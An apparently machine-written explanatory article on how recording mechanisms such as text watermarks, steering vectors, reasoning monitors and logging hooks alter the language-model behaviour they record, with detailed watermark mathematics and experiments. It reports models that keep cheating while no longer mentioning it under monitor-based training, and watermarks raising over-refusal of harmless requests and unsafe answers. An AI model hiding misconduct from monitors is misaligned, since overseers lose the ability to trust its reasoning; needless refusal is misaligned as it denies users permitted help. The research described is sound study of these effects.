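# When recording an AI model's behavior changes the behavior: watermarks, steering vectors, monitored reasoning and logging hooks

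## How a recording mechanism can change what it records

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. The companies and researchers who run these models often want to know afterwards where a text came from or how the model arrived at it, so they build tools called recording mechanisms into the generation process. Some of these tools hide a statistical pattern in the wording so that a detector can later identify the text as machine-written. Others copy the model's internal numbers to a file or read the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

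Many mechanisms for recording a language model's text change that text, though a good one would not. Software engineers call an older version of this problem the probe effect. Watson (2022), in *Kernels and Tracing*, a Cambridge lecture, defines it as an unintended change in a system's behavior caused by measuring it. Debugging code takes time to run, and the delay can alter the order in which parallel processes act, so a deadlock may disappear when an engineer attaches a debugger to look for it. Recording affects ordinary software largely through timing, but it can affect a language model through the numbers the model computes, the text it has already written, and later training.

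### How a language model writes text

A model generates text in a loop, adding one token (a word or a piece of a word) on each pass. Its vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026).

Each turn starts from the prefix, which is the prompt and all the text generated so far. The model converts every token in the prefix into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw in information from the positions before it. The internal numbers that result are the model's activations. From the last layer's activations at the newest position, the model computes one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

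p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the operator sets. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At a temperature of 0.5, the leading token's probability rises to 87%, so the output becomes more predictable. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

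Krishnamurthy (2026) points out in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* that a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed while it generates text. Two runs on the same prompt differ because the random draws differ. If the runs first differ at the fifth token, for example, the model generates every later token from different text.

Many current models write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the answer. The same loop generates this text and adds it to the same prefix, so the answer depends on it. Developers read the chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer, but it is also part of the process that produced the answer.

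Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which the developer has the model write several outputs for one prompt, scores each output, and adjusts the model so that the tokens in high-scoring outputs become more probable. Krishnamurthy illustrates this with nanochat, a small open-source project by Andrej Karpathy that can train a model on mathematics word problems. The program extracts the final number from each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It then subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the tokens of the successful attempt up with a weight of 0.75 and those of the three failures down with a weight of 0.25. Although the score depends only on the final number, the update also affects the tokens that led up to it, including the reasoning.

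### Where the mechanisms attach

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the generating program adds to text during sampling and that a detector with the secret key can find. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which modifies the sampling procedure but not training. Some watermarks favor a secret set of words, while distribution-preserving watermarks leave the probability of each token unchanged when averaged over secret keys. Researchers have tested both kinds for factual errors.

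Steering vectors and hooks act earlier, at the activations. A steering vector is a direction that developers add to the activations during generation to strengthen or weaken a behavior. It counts as a recording tool because developers can also measure activations along the same direction with a probe, a small classifier that detects a property in the activations without altering them. One use of steering is to suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A hook is code attached to a point in the computation, where it can copy or replace the values passing through, although a logging hook should only copy them.

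A monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads a model's reasoning, usually after the model has written it. Its effect on the monitored model depends mostly on how developers use its verdicts. Developers have trained models against such a monitor, and they have also graded only the answer or asked for a separate report. In some released models, they graded the reasoning by accident.

### Four routes of interference

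The simplest way for a recording mechanism to change what it records is to alter the model's computation or its choice of token directly. In the example above, adding 1 to the middle token's logit would raise its probability from 24% to 47%. A steering vector has a similar effect but acts one stage earlier, by changing the activations from which the logits are computed.

The direct change then has consequences through the prefix. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, separate the two effects for watermarks. They write the total change in a token's score as

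b + [z(token | marked prefix) − z(token | unmarked prefix)]

where b is the adjustment that the watermark makes at the current step and the bracket is the difference that the altered earlier text makes. They illustrate it with a model that has to report a date, May 12, from a document in its prompt. Earlier in the answer the watermark has led to the word "session" where the unmarked model would have written "meeting". The synonym is harmless in itself, but it slightly lowers the model's score for the correct date. The adjustment at the current step then tips the choice to May 21. Drift of this kind can outlast its cause, because later tokens still follow from the altered text after the watermark has stopped acting. For steering vectors and faulty hooks there is a further path. Generation programs usually store attention data from earlier positions instead of recomputing it, so altered activations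 can influence later positions even where the drawn token stayed the same.

A recording mechanism can also give the model evidence that someone is watching. A system prompt may mention that reviewers read the reasoning, or a test scenario may look artificial. This evidence enters the prefix as ordinary tokens and affects what the model generates next, so the mechanism can change the model's behavior without modifying its activations directly. A hook that silently copies values to a file cannot affect the model this way, because nothing about the copying reaches the prefix.

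Finally, developers may feed the record back into training. Suppose a monitor flags reasoning that mentions cheating on a task, and the developer lowers the reward for every flag. Reinforcement learning will make flagged reasoning rarer. But the penalty does not favor an output in which the model does not cheat over one in which it cheats without mentioning it, because neither is flagged. Feedback can also cross from one model to another. In their paper on Meta's *TextSeal* watermark, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on watermarked text inherits a detectable trace of the watermark. Switching the mechanism off at generation time does not undo these effects, because the weights have already changed. To measure them, researchers have to compare models trained with and without the feedback.

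### Changed behavior and false records

Interference can change the behavior or make the record inaccurate. In the date example, the behavior changes, but the detector still correctly identifies the text as machine-written. With the monitor, a model may cheat just as often after training as before but stop mentioning it in its chain of thought, so the record is no longer accurate. This is a loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behavior from its chain of thought.

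People often confuse changed behavior with a false record, perhaps because "the monitoring affected the model" can describe either, but the two require different tests. To find changed behavior, a researcher compares outputs with the mechanism on and off. A logging hook that records the wrong layer's values would pass this test because the outputs would stay the same. To find a false record, the researcher checks it against independent evidence of what the model did, such as a log of the files it edited.

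### What non-interference means

Non-interference means that, for every prompt, each possible output has the same probability with the mechanism on as with it off. The definition compares probabilities rather than individual texts because generation involves chance, and two runs on the same prompt would usually produce different texts even with the mechanism off.

The strength of a guarantee that recording leaves a model's output unchanged depends on what counts as an output. For watermarks, Sander and colleagues distinguish a guarantee about one token from a guarantee about a whole response, following definitions by Dathathri and colleagues. The token guarantee requires the program to pick each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it, averaged over the watermark's random numbers. A watermark can meet this condition and still distort the whole response.

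Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" a probability of 50% each, and the same three preceding words come up twice in one response. Assume for simplicity that the first choice does not affect the second. The unmarked model then produces big–big, big–large, large–big and large–large a quarter of the time each. Many watermarks compute their pseudo-random numbers from the secret key and the last few tokens, so when those tokens repeat, the numbers and the choice repeat too. The watermarked model therefore produces big–big half the time and large–large half the time. Each word still has a 50% chance in each place, but the mixed pairs never occur. A common fix is to apply the watermark only the first time a context occurs and to sample normally after that. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) notes that repeats of three or more tokens are rare within a response, so this fix leaves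 few tokens unmarked.

A watermark can preserve a model's distribution less easily across many responses than in one, because an operator typically keeps one key for a long time rather than averaging over keys. If a thousand users ask the same question, an unmarked model might begin about 500 answers with "big", while in the extreme case a watermarked model begins all thousand with the same word. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proves that no detectable watermark can preserve the model's distribution when users repeat a prompt under a fixed key. If a detector can work at all, the watermarked distribution differs from the model's own for at least some keys. A standard measure of the overlap between the two is therefore below 1, and it multiplies across independent responses. An overlap of 0.99 for one response shrinks to about 0.00004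 over a thousand.

A watermarking system can get around the theorem by keeping track of contexts and marking only new ones. *BiMark* (2025) describes this method, which Zhengmian Hu and colleagues proposed to meet their requirement that any number n of watermarked outputs have the same distribution as unwatermarked ones. Wu and colleagues' proof assumes that responses are independent draws, and under this method they are not. But the operator has to store the contexts, and a repeated answer carries less of the watermark or none.

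### Measuring interference

The basic test is an on/off comparison. A researcher runs the same model on the same prompts with and without the recording mechanism, keeps all other settings equal, and compares the results. This comparison is easy to misread on its own because outputs also differ by chance. A second run with the mechanism off, called a second-sample control, shows how large those chance differences are.

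Suppose a researcher asks a model the same 100 questions in three runs, two without a watermark and one with it. The two unmarked runs disagree on 10 answers, and the watermarked run disagrees with the first unmarked run on 13. Without the second unmarked run for comparison, the watermark would appear to have changed 13% of the answers. The comparison reduces the apparent effect to 3 answers, which may also be due to chance. If chance alone produces 10 disagreements on average, counts from about 4 to 16 are not unusual. If the watermarked run had disagreed on 30 answers, the watermark would be the likely cause of the excess.

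Counting disagreements can also miss a real effect. If the watermarked run disagrees on 10 answers, the same number as the control, the count shows no effect even if all 10 went from right to wrong. Two unmarked runs are interchangeable, so chance flips should go in both directions about equally often, and all 10 would go toward error only about once in a thousand trials. Ye and colleagues account for direction by subtracting the number of answers that a watermark turns from wrong to right from the number it turns from right to wrong. Chance flips then cancel on average, but not exactly in any one experiment, so a second unmarked run is still useful for showing how much the net figure varies by chance.

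Using the same random seed for both runs is only a partial substitute. Some watermarks replace the ordinary random draw with numbers computed from the key, so the seed no longer links the two runs.

Wu and colleagues express this control as a formula. For each prompt, they average a quality score over many responses and take the gap between the original model and the model under test. They then subtract the gap between the original model and an identical copy of itself, which measures the noise. On 10 summarization prompts with 1,000 responses each, two unmarked copies differed by 0.18 in perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model. A weak word-favoring watermark produced a gap of 0.11, which is below the noise. On translation quality, the same watermark produced a gap of 0.52 against noise of 0.12, so a watermark with no detectable effect on one measure may still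 affect another.

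## A watermark that favors some words over others

The most direct way to watermark a model's text is to raise the scores of some tokens just before the program draws one. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, known as the green-list watermark or KGW. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, and developers still build on the method. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* (2026), for example, describes a faster implementation.

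### How the green-list watermark works

Before each draw, the program runs the preceding token through a hash, a function that turns an input into a fixed but random-looking number. This number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list, holding a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, holding the rest. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token, applies softmax and draws the next token. The lists change with the preceding token, so a word that is green after "the" may be red after "a". An operator who wants to keep the lists private adds a secret key to the hash and may hash several preceding tokens instead of one.

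Kirchenbauer and colleagues started from a cruder version that never allowed a red token. That version fails when only one word fits. In many texts, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", and the rule would forbid it half the time. Adding a constant to the green tokens' scores avoids this, because a token the model is nearly certain of remains the most likely even when it is red.

The detector doesn't need the model. It recomputes the lists from the text, counts the green tokens and calculates a z-score, which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce:

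z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens and T is the total number of tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the watermarked text has 36 tokens, 28 of them green, and γ is 0.25. A writer who doesn't know the lists would produce about 9 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The text's z-score is therefore about 7.3, which would occur by chance in fewer than one in a trillion texts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 human texts.

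Repetition can make human writing look machine-written. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that keeps repeating the name will contain extra green tokens. The detector can avoid this error by counting each repeated pair only once.

A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 texts of roughly 200 tokens at each setting with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. With γ at 0.25, the detector found 73% of the watermarked texts when δ was 1 and 99.4% when δ was 2. It tended to miss texts in which each next word was largely predictable, such as near copies of passages the model had memorized. An operator who wants reliable detection from short texts therefore has a reason to choose a δ of about 2. *vllm sbw*, a software package that adds this kind of watermark, uses a δ of 2 and a γ of 0.25 by default.

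### What the added score does to the probabilities

Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. The program then rescales all the weights so they sum to 1.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 40% and the only other candidate 60%. If the first token is green and the second is red, the first token's weight becomes 0.4 × 7.4, or 2.96, while the second's stays at 0.6, so the first token's probability rises to about 83%. With the colors reversed, it falls to about 8%. If both tokens have the same color, nothing changes. When a quarter of the vocabulary is green, each of the two mixed cases occurs about 19% of the time. The first token's probability therefore changes drastically in more than a third of random colorings, but its average over all of them is 42%, close to the original 40%.

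Averaged over random colors, the probabilities change more when one token dominates. For example, a wrong token might have a probability of 1% and the right one 99%. If only the wrong token is green, its probability rises to about 7%. If only the right token is green, the wrong one falls to about 0.1%. The wrong token can therefore gain about 6 percentage points but lose less than 1, so its average probability rises to about 2%.

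The watermark flattens the distribution as well as marking it, somewhat as a higher temperature would. Raising the chance of a wrong token from 1% to 2% makes little difference at a single point, but an answer may contain many points where a wrong token is possible. With 20 of them, the chance of getting every one right falls from 82% to 67%, if the choices are independent.

This effect can multiply a token's average probability by at most 1 + (e^δ − 1)γ, as *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) shows by considering the green and red cases separately. At a δ of 2 and a γ of 0.25, the factor is 2.6. The flattening disappears when the model is completely certain of one token, because no other token can gain probability, and when all tokens are equally likely, because random colors favor each of them equally often.

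Kirchenbauer and colleagues concluded that the watermark has a negligible impact on text quality. They measured quality by perplexity, which is a poor measure of whether an answer is true or whether the model should have given it.

### Refusals, unsafe answers and truthfulness

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested those properties directly in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. Alignment here means the result of training a model to be helpful, truthful and unwilling to assist with harm. They compared unmarked answers with answers under the green-list watermark and under the Gumbel watermark, which is a distribution-preserving design that picks tokens with key-dependent random numbers.

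Their main experiments used four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, or weights: Phi-3-Mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They set the temperature at 1.0 so that the program sampled from the model's own probabilities. Each model faced three kinds of prompt:

- TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. GPT-4o-Mini, an OpenAI model, graded each answer from 0 to 5 against lists of correct and incorrect answers.
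- 3,819 harmful requests from five existing collections. A judge model labeled each answer as safe or unsafe and assigned unsafe ones to categories such as malware or economic harm.
- 680 harmless requests that look harmful on the surface, such as how to kill a Python process (that is, stop a running program). Refusing one of these counts as over-refusal.

Truthfulness fell in all four models under both watermarks, and it fell more under the green-list watermark. The effect on refusals varied by model. Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers with a watermark, but it also became more reluctant to answer anything that resembled a harmful request, and its over-refusal rose by 14.2% under the green-list watermark and 43.5% under the Gumbel watermark. In Qwen2-7B, over-refusal fell by 7.0% and 9.1% respectively, while unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. In LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, over-refusal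 stayed stable at 0.4%, and unsafe answers became more common. In some models, the green-list watermark led to as many as 200 additional answers in the economic-harm category and 75 in the malware category.

Verma and colleagues don't say whether the over-refusal figures are percentages of the number of refusals before watermarking or percentage points. Percentage points fit best, because 14.2% of the 680 harmless prompts is 97, and an appendix gives a value of about 100 for Phi-3-Mini, taken from a chart of changes in counts. If so, Phi-3-Mini would have refused about 97 more harmless requests under the green-list watermark and 296 more under the Gumbel watermark, while Qwen2-7B would have refused 48 and 62 fewer.

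Most of these changes are too large to be chance. Even in the worst case, where a model has a 50% chance of refusing each of the 680 prompts, two unmarked runs would seldom differ by more than about 37 refusals, and all four changes exceed that. For the 3,819 harmful prompts, the same worst case gives a difference of about 87 unsafe answers. Qwen2-7B's increase of about 149 under the Gumbel watermark is clearly larger, but its increase of about 46 under the green-list watermark may be noise.

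The counts of unsafe answers also depend on the judge. Han, Moon and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* that on prompts designed to get around safety training, watermarks can raise the number of answers that a judge model counts as harmful. By human judgment, the answers often give no more harmful help than unmarked ones. An example from Verma and colleagues shows how this could happen. When someone asks how to get a credit card in a dog's name, the unmarked LLaMA model answers that this is highly unlikely to work, while the watermarked one lists steps that begin with obtaining a valid identification number for the dog. The second answer is more compliant, but it would hardly help anyone commit fraud.

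Larger size did not reliably protect models from watermark interference. Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious under the green-list watermark, while Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both watermarks. Truthfulness dropped substantially in Mistral-Small-24B and barely changed in the other two. Within the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the increase in unsafe answers got smaller with model size under the green-list watermark and larger under the Gumbel watermark.

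Settings had more predictable effects. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, answer quality, as scored by a model trained on human preferences, fell steadily as δ increased, while the scores of unmarked answers stayed level. The repeated unmarked runs serve as a second-sample control, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance. The damage became noticeable at temperatures above about 0.6. This fits the previous example, where lowering the temperature to 0.5 would start the wrong token at about 0.01% instead of 1%, so even a tenfold increase would leave it rare. Many operators use temperatures around 0.7, so the results at 1.0 probably overstate the effect in ordinary use.

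### Why models shift in opposite directions

Verma and colleagues argue that alignment training carefully tunes a model's token probabilities and that a watermark disturbs them. A random number generator picks the green list without regard to meaning, so at the start of an answer it is as likely to favor "Sure" as "Sorry", whatever the user has asked. But Phi-3-Mini's larger shift came under the Gumbel watermark, which leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. Verma and colleagues suggest that this watermark changes which text the model writes by restricting the randomness of the draws. Neither explanation is enough to predict whether a given model will become more or less cautious.

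Flattening doesn't explain the pattern either. If a watermark only made unlikely choices more likely, a model that usually answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones would refuse harmless requests more often and harmful requests less often. Instead, Phi-3-Mini refused both kinds of request more often, while Qwen2-7B refused both less often.

Some of the shifts may also come from the way the hash works. Chat software typically places the same few tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Under a fixed key, a hash of those tokens produces the same green list for the first word of every answer. If the word that usually opens a refusal is green, the watermark pushes the model toward refusing on every prompt, harmful or harmless, and if it is red, away from refusing. The opening word stays in the prefix, so it influences the rest of the answer. Different models use different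 vocabularies, so the same key could make one model more cautious and another less so. If this explanation is right, some shifts should reverse under a different key, which researchers could check by repeating the on/off comparison with many keys. If the shifts stayed the same, their cause would more likely lie in the models.

### Why perplexity misses the damage

A watermark that adds to logits raises perplexity. *Look It Up* (2026) reports that one raised the median from 4.2 to 9.6 on 200-token texts from Llama 2 7B. *Flip, Don't Shuffle* finds that perplexity rises further with a larger δ or a smaller green list. An operator might therefore hope to use perplexity as a warning sign for other kinds of damage.

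Verma and colleagues tested whether perplexity tracks the damage by generating several watermarked answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity. If it did, this selection should have undone some of the damage. For LLaMA-3.1-8B under the green-list watermark, it did not improve the preference scores. It helped slightly under the Gumbel watermark, and in Qwen2.5-14B the gains were modest and soon leveled off as the number of candidates grew. It also did not consistently improve truthfulness or refusals. This makes sense because a needless refusal can be perfectly fluent, so perplexity may not rise at all when a model turns down 97 more harmless questions.

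The test shows that perplexity is a poor guide to which watermarked answer is better, but not that perplexity and damage are unrelated across watermarks of different strengths, since a larger δ worsens both. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) examines that relationship using medical exam questions. Perplexity rose with watermark strength in every model tested, but it did not correlate with losses in accuracy or reasoning quality. *OpenStamp* (2026) cites a similar conclusion from an earlier study by Ajith and colleagues, and so tests its own watermark on question-answering benchmarks as well as on perplexity. An operator who wants to know whether a watermark changes refusals needs to measure them directly.

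### Choosing among several marked answers

Verma and colleagues propose a repair, called Alignment Resampling, that leaves the watermark in place. For each prompt, the program generates two to four watermarked answers. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer.

Using two candidates restored much or all of the lost truthfulness, and using four brought it to or above the unmarked level in all four main models. Unsafe answers and over-refusals also fell, and some categories of unsafe answer dropped below their unmarked level. Using four candidates also largely restored the three larger models. The researchers repeated the main experiments with a different reward model and got similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini's over-refusal became slightly worse under the green-list watermark.

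They also derive a lower bound on the result. Let ε be the average reward that the watermark costs and σ the standard deviation of the rewards among watermarked answers to a prompt. If the rewards follow a normal distribution and the n candidates are independent, then

(average reward of the best of n marked answers) − (average reward of one unmarked answer) ≥ C√(log n) − ε

where C is σ/√(π log 2), or about 0.68σ. Two candidates gain 0.56σ and four gain at least 0.80σ. By this formula, it takes 16 candidates to double the gain from two. Two are enough if the watermark costs less than 0.56σ, which seems to have been the case in most of these experiments.

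The selection hardly affects detection, because every candidate carries the watermark. Verma and colleagues measured this for LLaMA-3.1-8B on 1,024 prompts, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5.9% of unmarked texts:

| Method | Watermarked texts missed, one answer | Watermarked texts missed, best of two |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 6.5% | 6.4% |
| Gumbel watermark | 2.5% | 3.3% |

The increase for the Gumbel watermark is about 8 texts, which chance could explain. These figures cover only two candidates, although some of the reported recoveries used four. The 5.9% false-alarm rate is also far higher than the 3 in 100,000 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues aimed for, and a stricter threshold would miss more watermarked texts.

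Generating two candidates doubles the amount of text the model has to produce, though it can produce them in parallel, and the reward model has to process both.

In the formula, ε does not depend on n, so the repair does not reduce the reward lost to the watermark's interference. Drawing more answers adds a gain that outweighs this loss, but choosing the best of several would improve unmarked answers too. If the rewards of unmarked answers vary as much as those of marked ones, the best of four unmarked answers would still beat the best of four marked ones by ε on average. Verma and colleagues' baseline is a single unmarked answer, so part of the apparent recovery is the ordinary benefit of selection.

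The procedure also does not restore the original distribution. A system that gives fewer unsafe answers than the unmarked model fails the test of non-interference, just as one that gives more does. Many users would welcome fewer unsafe answers, but the change would mislead someone who studies the watermarked answers to learn how the underlying model behaves. The reward model can also correct only what affects its scores. In the earlier example of a wrong date in a summary, it might well give May 12 and May 21 the same score.

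For the Gumbel watermark, the repair adds its own distortion. With a fixed key, this watermark always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so there are no alternatives to choose from. Verma and colleagues therefore added another random draw at each token. This produces different candidates, but it also pulls the token probabilities closer together. If there are two possible tokens and the model gives one a probability of 90%, that token comes out only about 82% of the time. The modified version no longer preserves the model's word probabilities, and preserving them was the main reason to prefer the Gumbel watermark to a green list.

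## Watermarks that keep the model's word probabilities

A program that draws tokens at random needs a source of random numbers, and a watermark can replace that source without changing the model's scores. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The players start from a randomly chosen digit and use each following digit as the next roll. The moves seem random to them, but anyone who knows pi and sees the whole list of moves can work out that the game probably used it.

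### The Gumbel-max rule

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the first watermark of this family in 2022. His method, Gumbel-max sampling, hashes the secret key together with the last few tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. To anyone without the key, these numbers look uniformly random. If the model gives token i a probability of p(i), the program picks the token with the largest value of

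r(i)^(1/p(i))

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller, and a less likely token gets a larger power. An unlikely token therefore wins only when its r is close to 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and the only other candidate 0.3. The powers are about 1.43 and 3.33, and two sets of random numbers work out as follows:

| r of the first token | r of the second token | First token's value | Second token's value | Choice |
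|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.05 | First |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.70 | Second |

Over many random values of r, the first token wins exactly 70% of the time. To see why, take any level x between 0 and 1. Token i's value falls below x when r(i) is below x^p(i), and because r(i) is uniform, this happens with probability x^p(i). The probability density of its value at x is the derivative, p(i)·x^(p(i)−1). Token i wins with that value if every other token falls below x. The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p(i), so this has probability x^(1−p(i)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all values of x gives

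P(token i wins) = ∫₀¹ p(i) · x^(p(i)−1) · x^(1−p(i)) dx = ∫₀¹ p(i) dx = p(i)

The powers of x cancel, and each token keeps the probability that the model gave it.

The detector recomputes r for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In text written without the key, each term averages 1. In marked text the average is higher, because the tokens chosen tend to have a high r. When two tokens are equally likely, the one with the higher r is always chosen, and its term averages 1.5. When the model is certain of a token, that token is chosen whatever its r, and the average is 1. Predictable text therefore carries little of the watermark. Repetition also causes problems for the detector because, as *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) notes, its false-alarm rate depends on the scored contexts being independent.

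### Tournament sampling in SynthID-Text

*Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that SynthID-Text has been in Google's Gemini products since 2024. SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. The program hashes the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every token a 0 or a 1 for each round. It then draws the entrants from the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times, and pairs them at random. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and the program breaks ties at random. The winners go on to the next round, which uses new 0s and 1s, until one token is left.

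A single match with the same two candidates shows why this preserves the probabilities. If the first token has a 1 and the second a 0, the first loses only when both entrants are the second token, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the values are reversed, the first wins only when both entrants are the first token, and the chance of that is 49%. The table compares this with a match between three entrants.

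| Values of the first and second token | First token wins, two entrants | First token wins, three entrants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 91% | 97.3% |
| 0 and 1 | 49% | 34.3% |
| Equal (half of all cases) | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 67.9% |

With two entrants, the first token gains 21 percentage points in one case and loses 21 in the other. With three, it gains 27.3 and loses 35.7, so on average the less likely token appears more often than the model's probabilities specify, much as it does under a green list. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-entrant version non-distortionary and offer the version with more entrants for operators who need stronger detection and accept some loss of quality.

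The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Running a 30-round tournament directly would require drawing more than a billion entrants, but a program can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this method slowed generation by only 0.57%.

### One token, one response, many responses

Both methods preserve the probabilities of a single token, averaged over keys, but as the "big" and "large" example showed, repeated contexts can still distort longer stretches of text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, define three levels of protection:

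| Level | What stays the same on average over keys | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Step-wise | The probability of each next token | Changing the scores, or using three entrants per match |
| Weak | The probability of each whole response | The same context occurring twice in one response |
| Strong | The probability of any set of responses | The same context occurring in two responses |

A key collision occurs when the program combines the same secret key with the same context more than once. Wu, Chen and colleagues argue that collisions are inevitable because the number of possible contexts is finite. Some watermarks use a token's position in the response as the context, which allows only about 10,000 to a million values. A context of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10^20 values, more than any operator will ever use, but collisions still occur because people do not write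 prompts at random. Two users who ask the same question produce a collision at the first token of the answer, and if that token is the same in both answers, they produce another at the second.

They also prove that under collisions, a watermark with no bias has no signal, which agrees with the later theorem on repeated prompts. Let q(k) be the probability that the marked program chooses a certain token under key k, and let p be the model's own probability. Step-wise protection requires the average of q(k) over all keys to equal p. When two responses share a key, the chance that both contain the token at that point is the average of q(k)². Strong protection requires this to equal p², as it would for two independent draws. But the average of q(k)² equals the square of the average of q(k) only if q(k) is the same for every key. So q(k) must equal p under every key, and the text contains no trace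 of the key for a detector to find.

In the running example, two unmarked answers both begin with the more likely token 49% of the time. Under Gumbel-max sampling with one key, the two answers always begin with the same token, so the figure rises to 70%. A single-round tournament raises it only to 51% but leaves a much weaker signal. Further rounds strengthen the signal but use up the remaining randomness. After 30 rounds, two draws from equally likely tokens would match more than 90% of the time.

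### What collisions do to the output

Wu, Chen and colleagues measured the effect by generating 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts under a fixed key. They compared average quality prompt by prompt, with two unmarked runs as the control. On BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human translation, the two unmarked runs differed by 0.77 points. The green-list watermark at a δ of 2 produced a gap of 3.78 points, and Gumbel-max sampling a gap of 5.64.

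Lost variety alone would produce nearly all of the gap measured for Gumbel-max sampling, so the gap is not evidence that Gumbel-max makes translations worse than a green list does. The measure counts gaps in either direction, and under a fixed key nearly all 100 responses to a prompt are the same text, so their average is in effect a single draw. By sampling theory, a single draw should lie about seven times as far from an average of 100 draws as two such averages lie from each other. The measured ratio is 7.3 for translations and 6.2 for perplexity on summaries. When the researchers generated only one response per prompt, the distribution-preserving watermarks showed no significant change in quality.

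Lost variety can still affect behavior. As with the green list, if the hash covers only the fixed tokens that chat software places before every answer, every answer starts from the same random numbers. Suppose the model has to open with either a refusal or an offer of help, and the refusal's r is 0.9 while the offer's is 0.3. The Gumbel-max rule then picks the refusal for every prompt on which the model gives it a probability above 8%. If the two numbers are swapped, that threshold rises to 92%. The average over keys is unchanged, but with one fixed key the model is consistently more or less cautious. This could explain Phi-3-Mini's large rise in over-refusal under the Gumbel watermark.

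A weaker watermark reduces the problem. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed the beta-watermark, which uses the key to shuffle the tokens and lays their probabilities end to end along a line. It then samples from the first half of the line with probability β and from the second half otherwise. β can range from 0 to 0.5, and at 0.5 the watermark disappears. Raising β from 0 to 0.3 cut the translation gap from 1.24 to 0.86, close to the control. But it also cut the share of marked texts detected from 95% to 41%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts.

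### Skipping contexts, rotating keys and using two keys

Skipping the watermark when a context repeats protects a single response, and storing contexts for longer protects several. Dathathri and colleagues use K for the number of recent responses whose contexts are stored. They mostly set K to 1, which protects each response separately, and accept that answers to the same prompt become less varied. The same context can still appear in different users' conversations.

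An operator can also change the secret key from time to time. The detector then has to try every key that might have produced a text, and each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. If a single key wrongly flags a share f of human texts, then M keys together flag

1 − (1 − f)^M

With an f of 1% and 100 keys, the detector would flag 63% of human texts. An operator could bring that down to about 1% by lowering f to 0.01%. Wu, Chen and colleagues take the 63% as proof that using many keys is impractical, but their calculation holds the threshold fixed. With the lower f, the detector needs longer texts, and checking 100 keys takes 100 times as much computation as checking one. Changing the key daily also doesn't help when a thousand people ask the same question on the same day, because their answers all use the same key.

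TextSeal, Meta's watermark, uses two keys. Before each token, the program picks the second key with probability α and the first key otherwise, then applies the Gumbel-max rule. Each key preserves the probabilities of a single token, so the mixture does too. When the first word has two equally likely options and α is 0.5, two answers to the same prompt agree on that word 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked model and 100% for a single key. If a context repeats within a response, the program can use the other key for the second occurrence, so it has to skip the watermark only from the third occurrence onward.

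This variety makes detection harder because the detector has no record of which key the program used for each token. It scores every token under both keys and averages the results. For an evenly balanced choice, the score averages 1.5 under the key that the program used and 1 under the other, so the combined score averages 1.25. Averaging also reduces the noise, but at an α of 0.5 the detector still needs about twice as much text for the same confidence.

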